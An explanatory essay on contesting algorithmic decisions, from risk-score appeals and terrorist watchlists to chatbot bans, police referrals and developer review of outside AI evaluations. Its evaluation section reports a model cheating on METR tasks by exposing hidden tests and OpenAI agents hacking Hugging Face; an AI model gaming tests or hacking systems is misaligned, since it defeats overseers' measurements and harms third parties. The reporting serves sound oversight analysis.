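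Suppose loan reviewers did equally well with 1,000 refusals, of which 100 were wrong. They would reverse 80 of the wrong refusals and nearly 400 of the right ones. In the study, stricter settings also produced fewer false matches but made the remaining ones harder to spot. Reviewers may therefore find it harder to catch errors as software improves.

Studies give mixed results on how people use risk scores. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), participants in one laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. Judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while other studies found that officials often overrode the advice. Overruling the advice more often does not always improve decisions. Some judges did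 better than the algorithm, but in one study of sentencing, a defendant's race helped predict when judges would depart from the advice, and Black defendants tended to get longer sentences.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes earlier research in which staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The paper also proposes giving reviewers different scores for the same person to see whether their decisions change. If they do, the reviewers are passing on at least some of the score's errors.

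Field trials can also compare decisions made with and without a score. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a trial in which some child protection teams saw a risk score and others did not. The tool reduced racial disparities among children with low scores. Such a trial can show whether a score improves decisions overall, but not whether it was wrong about one child, which is what an appeal reviewer has to decide.

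The Harvard Law Review doubts that the warnings required after *Loomis* will help judges decide how much to discount a COMPAS score, because the warnings mention criticisms of COMPAS without indicating how serious they are. Judges may also anchor on the score, meaning that their own estimates move towards it even when they distrust it.

Reviewers on appeal have some advantages over people in these experiments. They know that someone objects, and they may have new evidence. To reduce anchoring, they could study the case and write down a provisional decision before they see the score. An organisation could check their work by giving them unmarked test cases with known answers, some where the original decision was right and some where it was wrong.

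### What a working procedure needs

The deadline for reviewing a disputed score has to fit the decision. An employer might have to answer within days, before it fills the job, while a lender could take a few weeks. There also has to be a penalty for missing the deadline, as in credit reporting, where an entry that isn't confirmed in time is deleted. A lender that runs late could lose the right to rely on the score and have to decide again without it, though it would be reckless to make it approve every such loan.

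The burden of proof should shift from the applicant to the organisation. An applicant who shows a serious possibility of error should get a review, as Huang and Grote suggest. The organisation has the model and the data, so it should then have to show that its facts are right, that the model works for people like her and that someone has considered what she added. It shouldn't have to prove that she would have defaulted, because it can't, and requiring that would abolish scoring. If it has lost the records, she should get the benefit of the doubt. Stewart would make organisations keep logs for three years.

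Whether to suspend the decision during a review depends on who would be harmed by waiting. Michigan's unemployment agency could have waited for someone to check the computer's fraud findings before collecting penalties, at little risk to anyone. Suspending a loan refusal makes no sense, because the lender would have to pay out the money before deciding. If a platform has banned someone as dangerous, automatically lifting the ban could put others at risk, so a quick provisional review would be better.

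The reviewer should not work for the team that made the decision. Published criteria would help people judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. Automatically sending rejected appeals to an outside body, as Medicare Advantage does, would also protect people too tired or ill to appeal twice.

A correction has to reach everyone who received the score, so the organisation must keep a list of recipients. European law requires organisations to tell recipients about corrected personal data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. American credit bureaus have to notify recent recipients only if the consumer asks. Neither rule makes an employer reconsider someone it rejected because of the old score. If the fault was in the model and not in the person's file, other people probably have wrong scores too, and the organisation should rescore them without waiting for complaints.

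## Can a safety flag be contested if its basis must stay secret?

A person can often contest a safety flag without learning how the system raised it, if she knows what she is accused of and can prove a fact that counts against it. If the allegation itself is secret, she depends on someone else to find the mistake, and sometimes they do. When US citizens and residents on the terrorist watchlist asked for a review, officials removed or downgraded more than a third of them, usually without telling them they had been listed.

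### The case for secrecy

US officials rarely tell people whether they are on the watchlist. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), officials say that people who learned their status could change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. They also say that disclosure could expose the government's sources and methods.

The worry about alerting a flagged person is strongest when that person suspects nothing. Police who are secretly watching a suspect have an obvious reason not to tell him. But a passenger who can't board a flight or a user locked out of an account already knows that something is wrong.

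People can evade a secret screening system if they can see whom it flags. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) describes how a terrorist group could beat a passenger profile without knowing what is in it. The group sends its members on several harmless flights, notes who gets extra searches, and assigns the attack to someone the system never picks.

Airports can make this signal less reliable by also searching people at random. From December 2021 to September 2023, US citizens and residents sent the government about 20,000 complaints about travel screening, and by GAO's count only 1.5% were related to the watchlist. A traveller can therefore infer almost nothing from one search, though he could infer a good deal from being searched on ten separate flights.

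Where a warning would help a dangerous person, the answer may be to delay it. Under American wiretap law, for example, the people named in a wiretap order normally get notice within 90 days after the tapping ends, but a judge can postpone the notice for good cause.

Protecting sources is a better reason for permanent secrecy. If a suspect attended a meeting with only two other people, the suspect may be able to work out which of them talked from an accusation that mentions the meeting. AI companies seldom have this problem, because their evidence is usually what the user typed. They could show the user the conversation without exposing anyone, unless the flag came from another user's tip.

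### Facts that are hard to fake

AI companies have more reason to hide the detection method, since a user who knows which phrases trigger a flag can choose others. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this kind of behaviour as a game in which the organisation publishes its rule and people then decide whether to alter the information it uses. Suppose someone's true details are x, and pretending to be x′ would get him past the rule. If the pretence costs him c(x, x′) and passing is worth v, he will pretend whenever

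c(x, x′) < v.

People can reword a question with almost no effort, but they would struggle to fake ten years of employment at a hospital. They can't change their date of birth, though they can lie about it or borrow a document.

Colombia's government used an easily manipulated poverty score, based on a household survey, to decide who could get benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that after local officials got the formula in the late 1990s, scores began to bunch just below the cut-off.

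A published rule can still work if its designers expect people to game it. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe an experiment in Kenya with an app that paid people according to how they used their phones. When people knew the rules, one that allowed for how hard each habit was to change did better than one built in the ordinary way.

Secrecy can also backfire. *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, by Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), considers people who must guess a hidden rule from what happened to others. If the organisation designed the rule on the assumption that people would understand it, wrong guesses can make its predictions less accurate than if it had published the rule.

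This research mostly concerns loans, benefits and small payments. A terrorist who needs to pass only once may try much harder than a loan applicant, so the research doesn't show that companies should publish their classifiers. But a terrorist can open several accounts to test what gets flagged, while a crime novelist with one account doesn't know what to avoid. Keeping methods secret probably delays determined people more than it stops them.

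A person contesting a flag can also use facts that are hard to fake. The novelist flagged for asking about poisons could send the company a publishing contract that she signed a year earlier. This would give the company useful evidence about her without revealing anything about its classifier. The contract wouldn't prove that she is harmless, but it would make harmful intent less likely, since few people planning to poison someone would have one.

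### The travel watchlist

The FBI's Threat Screening Center keeps the terrorist watchlist. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* reports that the list held more than a million people, including about 6,000 Americans, at the latest count. Most listings require "reasonable suspicion" that the person is involved in terrorism. The No Fly List, the strictest part of the watchlist, also requires that the person pose a threat of an attack. People on other parts may face extra searches.

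Travellers can ask for redress through the DHS TRIP programme. The Department of Homeland Security expects about 26,000 applications a year, according to PolicyRisk's *TSA Wants Feedback on Its Fix-My-Extra-Screening Program*. GAO tallied the outcomes of the 289 watchlist-related inquiries among the 20,000 from US citizens and residents.

| Outcome | Inquiries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
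| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part | 9 | 3% |

Excluding cases of mistaken identity, 268 inquiries came from people who were on the list, and 97 of these (36%) led to removal or a milder listing. That is a high rate for applicants who mostly couldn't know what to argue against. The 36% isn't an error rate, because officials also remove people whose circumstances have changed, such as by cutting ties with a suspect. People outside government also can't tell how many of the 171 unchanged listings were wrong. If about 6,000 Americans were listed, only around one in twenty applied, though the comparison is rough because GAO's figures include permanent residents.

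Most applicants get a letter that doesn't confirm whether they were on the list. It may say that the government has made any necessary changes to their records, and it may include a seven-digit number to enter when they book flights, so that screeners stop confusing them with someone else. This is a decent remedy for people whose names resemble a listed person's, because they can prove who they are without seeing any intelligence. It is nearly useless for others. *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, found that the process gives travellers no information they can act on.

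Until 2015, the US government would not tell people who were refused boarding whether they were on the No Fly List. Thirteen Americans sued, and in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) a federal judge in Oregon held that the procedure violated due process because it gave them no meaningful way to contest their listing. The government then changed the procedure so that US citizens and residents who are refused boarding can learn whether they are on the list and, where possible, why. They can send evidence in reply, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court accepted the new procedure, although the government still withheld some of its reasons and evidence.

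Only nine people asked for reasons during the period GAO studied. By the end of it, officials had moved one of them off the No Fly List, and the other eight were still waiting. So the 88 people who got off the watchlist apparently did so without learning why they had been listed.

People on the less restrictive lists have no such procedure. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), another appeals court held that delays and searches at airports and borders were not serious enough to entitle them to one.

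Secrecy can hide ordinary mistakes. In 2004 an FBI agent misread the instructions on a form, ticked the wrong boxes, and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco's airport in January 2005. She sued, and the government fought for years to keep its reasons secret. The agent discovered his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013.

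A lawsuit can prompt a review even before a judge rules. GAO describes an informal policy that gives agencies ten days to update the file of anyone who has both sued and filed a watchlist-related inquiry, and some of these people may come off the list. Removal helps the plaintiff but can end the case before a court examines the evidence. The government argued that Yonas Fikre's lawsuit was moot because it had taken him off the No Fly List while the case was pending. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let him continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons.

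### Flags on chatbot users

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company polices ChatGPT. Software scans what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then review flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. A banned user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", wording that could suggest the decision is already made. OpenAI also has a help page that lists possible reasons for a ban, from nudity to scams, but a user can't learn from it which one applied to her.

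Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes totals. The table combines *Platform Security* (2025), the later editions titled *System Trust and Reporting* (2025 and 2026), and Anthropic's figures for the period between them.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
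| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both rose roughly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, but we can't tell which from the totals. The totals also cover much more than dangerous use, since Anthropic bans people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country. Many of the banned accounts may be fake, as most accounts Facebook closes probably are.

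Someone banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in and export her data, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. She can therefore reread everything she wrote, which gives her more information than a watchlisted traveller gets, but she may have to guess which message led to the ban. EU law requires services that host users' content to give the facts behind a suspension, but Anthropic treats only certain features of Claude as covered.

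Appeals can also fail when a fault affects many accounts at once. In 2026 OpenAI wrongly deactivated some accounts because of a technical problem. On the company's forum, one user who got a ban email on 5 June described an automated rejection of their appeal (*Account Deactivated*). In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a staff member called a user's frustration understandable, especially if OpenAI had processed the appeal before the broader fix. These are only two complaints, but a reviewer who sees one account at a time can easily miss a fault that would be obvious across many accounts.

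Age estimates are easier to contest. OpenAI guesses users' ages from signals such as the hours when they are active, and gives a more restricted ChatGPT to those it thinks are under 18. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company is working to apply stricter limits on information about violence to these users, even if their chats show no violent intent. An adult can correct the guess by verifying her age with a selfie or an identity document. She never learns which habits made her seem young, but she doesn't need to know them to prove her age. She does, however, have to hand over sensitive data to correct the company's mistake.

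A flag on a biology or computer security question is hard to settle with a document, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same thing. Companies have begun to check who is asking. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity to get fuller help with their work. It has a similar arrangement for vetted life science customers. Checking where someone works is a sensible test because a laboratory job is hard to fake, but it does little for a self-taught researcher with no employer to vouch for her.

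Improving the detector can help more people than appeals do. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse images. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that in early tests it flagged 48% fewer images than before while catching the same number of abusive ones. If partners' reviewers used to get 1,000 flagged images, they would now get 520, which means 480 fewer false alarms without anyone having to complain. OpenAI also began to warn ChatGPT users who request such material and suspend them for 24 hours, and to ban repeat offenders permanently. If a flag is wrong, a one-day suspension does far less damage than a permanent ban.

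### When should a company tell the police?

OpenAI flagged and banned a ChatGPT user in 2025 but did not tell the police, because it judged that the case did not meet its standard for reporting. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* argues that the company should stop waiting for an "imminent and credible" risk and report credible signs of violence sooner.

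TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* reported that OpenAI referred cases to the police if its reviewers considered them "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In April 2026 OpenAI kept the word "imminent" but described its criteria as flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will call the police.

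How low the threshold should be depends on what a false report does to someone. Let p be the chance that a user would otherwise commit violence, H the harm that a report would prevent, and C the harm of reporting someone harmless. Reporting does more good than harm when pH > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + H).

If failing to report a violent person does 99 times as much harm as reporting a harmless one, the company should report anyone with at least a 1% chance of violence. Of every 100 people who only just meet that threshold, 99 would be harmless. That might be acceptable if a report led to a short visit from someone trained to help, but not if it led to weeks in jail, because reporting a harmless person would then do much more harm. A quick way to clear someone's name also reduces that harm, so people who want companies to report more users have a good reason to support a right to contest the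 reports.

The calculation assumes that the company can estimate p, which is hard when violence is as rare as in the earlier base-rate example. It also leaves out the police time spent on false reports and the people who will stop confiding violent thoughts if they expect a chatbot company to report them.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. It didn't disclose how many led to arrests or charges, or which countries they concerned (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing those details or the number of accounts it bans.

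One referral led to the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) reports the allegation that he used ChatGPT to record his intention to kill his eight-year-old son and avoid paying child support. OpenAI passed the information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo recounts that the authorities held the farmer for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies might make him look better or worse, but nobody can judge the conversation properly without them.

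Anthropic has also reported users to police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two reports within six weeks, one about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports. Without one, a user who thinks a report was unjustified can't show that the company broke its own rules.

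### Four ways to test secret evidence

Courts and agencies have developed several compromises between full disclosure and none.

| Procedure | What the person learns | What she still can't challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the allegation | The main accusation | Details that the summary omits, and the reliability of the source |
| Security-cleared advocate | Little beyond any summary | Evidence that only she could explain |
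| Inspection by a judge or regulator | Usually just the result | Any of the secret evidence, unless the inspector spots the problem |
| Review without disclosure | Perhaps not even the result | The allegation, the evidence and the quality of the review |

A summary of secret evidence is useful if it is specific. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights gave the example of a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could produce an alibi without knowing who had named him. A summary that only accused him of "links to extremists" would give him nothing to disprove. The same year, Britain's highest court ruled on control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. It held that people under these orders must be given enough detail to answer the allegations, even if some of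 the evidence stays secret.

In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can see the secret evidence and challenge it in a closed hearing. But after seeing it, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with the person it concerns without the court's permission. Suppose the evidence is that a woman met a known extremist in a café. She could explain that he is her cousin and they were planning a wedding, but the advocate can't ask her without that permission. This procedure is also too expensive for all but the most serious cases. Anthropic alone would have needed advocates for 398,000 appeals in six months.

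A judge can inspect the secret evidence and check whether it supports the accusation. The EU's highest court chose a version of this approach for trade secrets. The weakness is that the judge hears only one side. In Ibrahim's case, a judge who read only the agent's form might have thought it was in order. Asking for the evidence behind the ticked boxes would have shown that there was none.

A regulator can notice patterns across many cases, but it has to exist and be independent. Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files, and the board has helped uncover improper surveillance by the FBI. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* reports that President Trump fired the board's three Democratic members in January 2025. The one remaining member was still serving alone in April 2026, when the board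 backed the government's surveillance powers, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

Reviewing a flag without disclosing its basis takes the fewest resources of any method, and the watchlist figures show that it can correct some listings. It works best for mistaken identity, because the applicant can show who she is without seeing the evidence, and worst when the flag rests on a true fact with an innocent explanation, because she doesn't know what to explain.

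For most chatbot bans, the company could easily provide a specific summary. It could show the user the message that led to the ban and name the rule the message broke, while keeping its classifier secret. If the company worries that even this would teach people what to avoid, it could give the message's date and subject instead of its text. An outside inspector could then check a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. If the company reported a user to the police, it could give the user the same information once doing so would no longer endanger anyone or spoil an investigation.

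## Should developers see and answer a model evaluation before it is published?

Developers should see a draft evaluation and be able to correct it, but the evaluator should decide what it says and when it appears. Developers of closed models often have more power, because outsiders can't test such a model thoroughly without their help. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies AI agents, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions. Developers that let anyone download their models, as several Chinese companies do, may have no say. European rules on ratings of companies take a middle position, giving the rated company one or two working days to point out factual errors but no power to stop publication.

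### What the developer controls

An outside evaluation of a closed model usually starts with a contract. The developer then gives the evaluator access to one or more versions of the model. The evaluator runs its tasks, grades the results and drafts a report, and the developer checks the draft, at least for confidential information.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the tests and answers to some questions about risk. All of this improved the evaluation, and OpenAI could have refused any of it. OpenAI also has outside reviewers assess its testing methods and outside subject experts try the model on real tasks from their fields.

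The developer largely sets the timetable too. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR got its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. For GPT-5.5, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had eight days. Evaluators on such schedules have little time to investigate even a good objection.

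Questioning a company about itself is even harder. A METR employee recalls on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of losing control of an AI. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR saw them.

Researchers can also test a commercial model as ordinary customers, but they then depend on the developer's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer fully protected good-faith researchers, and that company policies often discouraged such research.

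### METR's changing terms

METR discloses more than most evaluators about its dealings with developers, and its terms have varied a great deal.

| Project | What the company could do before publication | What METR says changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Qwen, 2025 | Nothing, as neither company took part | Not applicable |
| Risk report on four companies, early 2026 | Withdraw silently, redact its own information, comment on a draft for a week | Minor edits for accuracy, some added information |
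| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve the text | No conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| OpenAI hacking incident, August 2026 | Set the scope, redact non-public information, comment on the text | Factual corrections, plus edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

OpenAI had a right of approval over METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report, and could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says that is what happened. METR warns readers not to treat the report as formal oversight.

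The cuts METR has described sound mostly harmless. Sato, who works there, lists what METR removed from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. In METR's (2025) review of how OpenAI had tested the risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, which didn't affect the conclusions.

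The four-company report was more independent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, but none of them could veto the public text. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. METR acknowledges that it still left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

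Any of the four could also have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

A veto over publication can mislead readers even if developers never edit a report. Suppose evaluators complete 100 evaluations and 40 of them embarrass the developer. If developers block half of those 40, the public sees 80 reports, of which 20 are embarrassing. The share of embarrassing reports falls from 40% to 25%, yet evaluators can truthfully state in every published report that the developer did not change the conclusions.

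A developer's comments on a draft can also affect its message. In August, three researchers investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and its comments led to edits in emphasis and tone as well as corrections. The researchers stand by their substantive claims, but they say their drafting was influenced by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR didn't get to see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it was published.

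An evaluator that depends on voluntary access faces a dilemma. If METR insisted on complete control, some developers would probably refuse to take part, and the public might learn less. Cooperating with OpenAI clearly helped in this case, because when METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and provided many more transcripts.

### Other evaluators and public rankings

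Evaluators can also depend on developers financially. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses their models for free, which was worth roughly $400,000 in the hacking investigation. Apollo Research, which tests models for behaviour such as deception, generally charges the companies it works for a market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) described plans to sell safety tools to companies that develop or use advanced AI agents. A developer could therefore buy Apollo's tools while Apollo evaluates its models.

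The American and British governments have institutes that test models before release under voluntary agreements. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and gave the company their findings before launch. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that working with both institutes led to concrete improvements to its systems. Early notice is most valuable in pre-release testing, because the developer can fix a weak safeguard before anyone exploits it. The institutes have said much less than METR about how much a developer can influence what they publish.

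Public rankings of companies rely mainly on what companies disclose, so access matters less. For its first transparency index, in 2023, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models sent developers their draft scores and let them contest individual items, which the format makes easy. For example, the *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a 0 for disclosing the instructions it gives to people who produce training data. OpenAI could overturn that score by pointing to a page where it had published them.

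The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades companies on safety, sends them a questionnaire and publishes their answers, so readers can compare a company's account with its grade. In one answer, a company confirmed that it used outside testers but preferred not to name them. Companies can use the questionnaire to supply evidence before the grading, but not to object to mistakes the graders make afterwards.

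### Mistakes in the tests

Some evaluation errors are easy to prove. For example, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may have wrong answers in its answer key. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 5,700 questions from a widely used general knowledge benchmark and estimated that 6.5% contained an error. Of the virology questions they examined, 57% did. The errors included unclear questions and questions with more than one correct answer.

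The effect on a score is simple to work out. If e is the share of faulty questions, k the share of sound questions that the model gets right, and r the share of faulty ones on which its answer happens to match the key, then

measured score = (1 − e)k + er.

If a fraction e of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − e. This barely mattered when models got half the questions right, but it matters a good deal now that the best models are close to the maximum score on many benchmarks.

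In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. If so, a model that answered every one of those questions correctly would score only about 71%. The exam's creators estimated that about 18% of a similar group of questions had problems, which would raise that score to about 82%. Even errors in an answer key may therefore be disputed.

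Tests of software skill can fail in other ways. In the benchmark SWE-bench, a model tries to fix a real fault in a program, and hidden tests check the repair. In 2024 OpenAI had professional programmers screen 1,699 of the problems, and they judged that 61% had tests that might reject a correct repair and 38% gave too little information. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators kept 500 sound problems, and GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33%. The score also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so dropping hard problems could explain only some of the rise.

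An evaluator may also fail at elicitation, or getting the model to perform as well as it can. Google DeepMind researchers achieved a 29% success rate on a set of hacking challenges for beginners. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, later reached 95% on the same set using simple techniques such as letting the model plan and make several attempts. Palisade also used newer models, so the techniques explain only part of the difference. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots, which wouldn't show what they can do as agents with tools. The developer often knows best how to set up its model, which is a strong reason to consult it before testing begins.

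The result can also depend on a judgment about what counts as success. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by submitting code that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
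|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. A developer that saw the transcripts might show that METR had wrongly classified an attempt as cheating. But the evaluator should choose between the rows, because that choice is a matter of method. Publishing all three figures, as METR did, is better than negotiating a single one with the developer.

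### Developers won't report every mistake

A developer has good reason to search for errors that make it look bad and little reason to mention any others. Suppose a biology test has errors in its answer key, so a model scores 60% when it should have scored 80%. If the test measures dangerous knowledge, correcting the key would make the model look riskier, so the developer may not report the errors.

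The incentive is not always so clear. OpenAI's work on SWE-bench made its own model look more capable on a benchmark it was using partly to assess risk, but a higher programming score also helps to sell a model. The danger is greatest for tests that customers don't care about, such as whether a model can evade its monitors.

Evaluators can reduce this bias by asking the developer to confirm specific facts, whether or not they help its case: which version was tested, which safeguards were on, which tools the model had, and whether it performed as well as in the company's own tests. Someone with the opposite incentive, such as a rival developer or an outside critic, could also check the draft.

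Evaluators find developers' mistakes as well. In its 2025 review of the gpt-oss tests, METR made four urgent recommendations about elicitation, and OpenAI followed them all. METR also asked for clearer criteria for classifying a model as high risk, but OpenAI only partly provided them because it didn't share its thresholds.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with its conclusion only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests. Anthropic planned changes to its report, and METR published a second review that reflected them but advised readers to use the original. Because both versions are public, readers can see what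 the exchange changed.

Developers also misreport other people's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally reported the model's scores on the public questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. A correction on 24 November replaced them with scores that the benchmark's foundation had reported on a semi-private set. Anthropic had also stated that it trained the model only on the benchmark's public training questions, when it had used some public test questions too. The foundation might have caught this if it had seen the page before release. Developers who want to check what evaluators write about them should offer evaluators the same chance.

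### Chinese models and the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing institute, has evaluated several Chinese models that anyone can download. CAISI can run these models on its own computers without the developer's permission, so the developer has no contract through which to demand changes to the evaluation.

In 2025, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In the announcement by NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The tests may have been sound, but a government promoting its own country's companies has an interest in the outcome. A published reply from DeepSeek would have helped readers judge the findings, even if CAISI had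 rejected every point.

In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models, based on a particular suite of benchmarks. DeepSeek couldn't disprove that figure with a single document, but it could argue that CAISI had left out things its model does well or had set the model up badly.

The developer can also make those arguments after publication, and outsiders can check some of them by downloading the same model. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, makes checking easier by describing its benchmarks and test setup. CAISI also used Z.ai's own published results as a source, which is a very limited way of hearing the developer's side.

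Developers don't always want to correct a high score. CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, and outperformed GLM-5.2. That result will attract some customers, although others will see it as a warning.

These companies can't catch mistakes before publication, but they also can't soften or bury a finding. METR's evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen have the same advantage; its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks them "No company involvement". CAISI could have given developers a few days' notice with little trouble and without losing that independence.

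### What ratings and inspections suggest

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. Since 2013, EU law has required them to tell the rated party its rating and the main grounds for it at least one full working day before publication, up from 12 hours, so that the party can point out factual errors. The agency must also disclose whether it changed the rating after showing it to the rated party. AI evaluators could easily adopt the same disclosure rule.

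Standard & Poor's gave the US government a similar chance on 5 August 2011, when it sent the Treasury a draft explaining why it was about to downgrade American debt. Officials found a $2 trillion mistake in the draft's spending projections. Correcting it reduced the agency's forecast of government debt in 2021 from 93% of national income to 85%. Standard & Poor's fixed the figure and went ahead with the downgrade that evening, saying that the error hadn't affected its decision.

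The Treasury complained that the agency had changed its reasoning to fit a decision it had already made. The Treasury may have been right, and a few hours was too short to reconsider properly. But the episode shows that a powerful subject can correct an important error without getting its way.

Credit ratings also show how an assessed firm can influence its assessor without a veto. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's, which already charged the companies it rated, with Standard & Poor's, which charged investors until 1974 and gave lower ratings on average. When Standard & Poor's began charging companies, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. This suggests that who pays matters more than who sees the draft, though the study didn't test the effect of advance notice. For AI evaluators, free access and the hope of future invitations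 could have a similar effect to fees.

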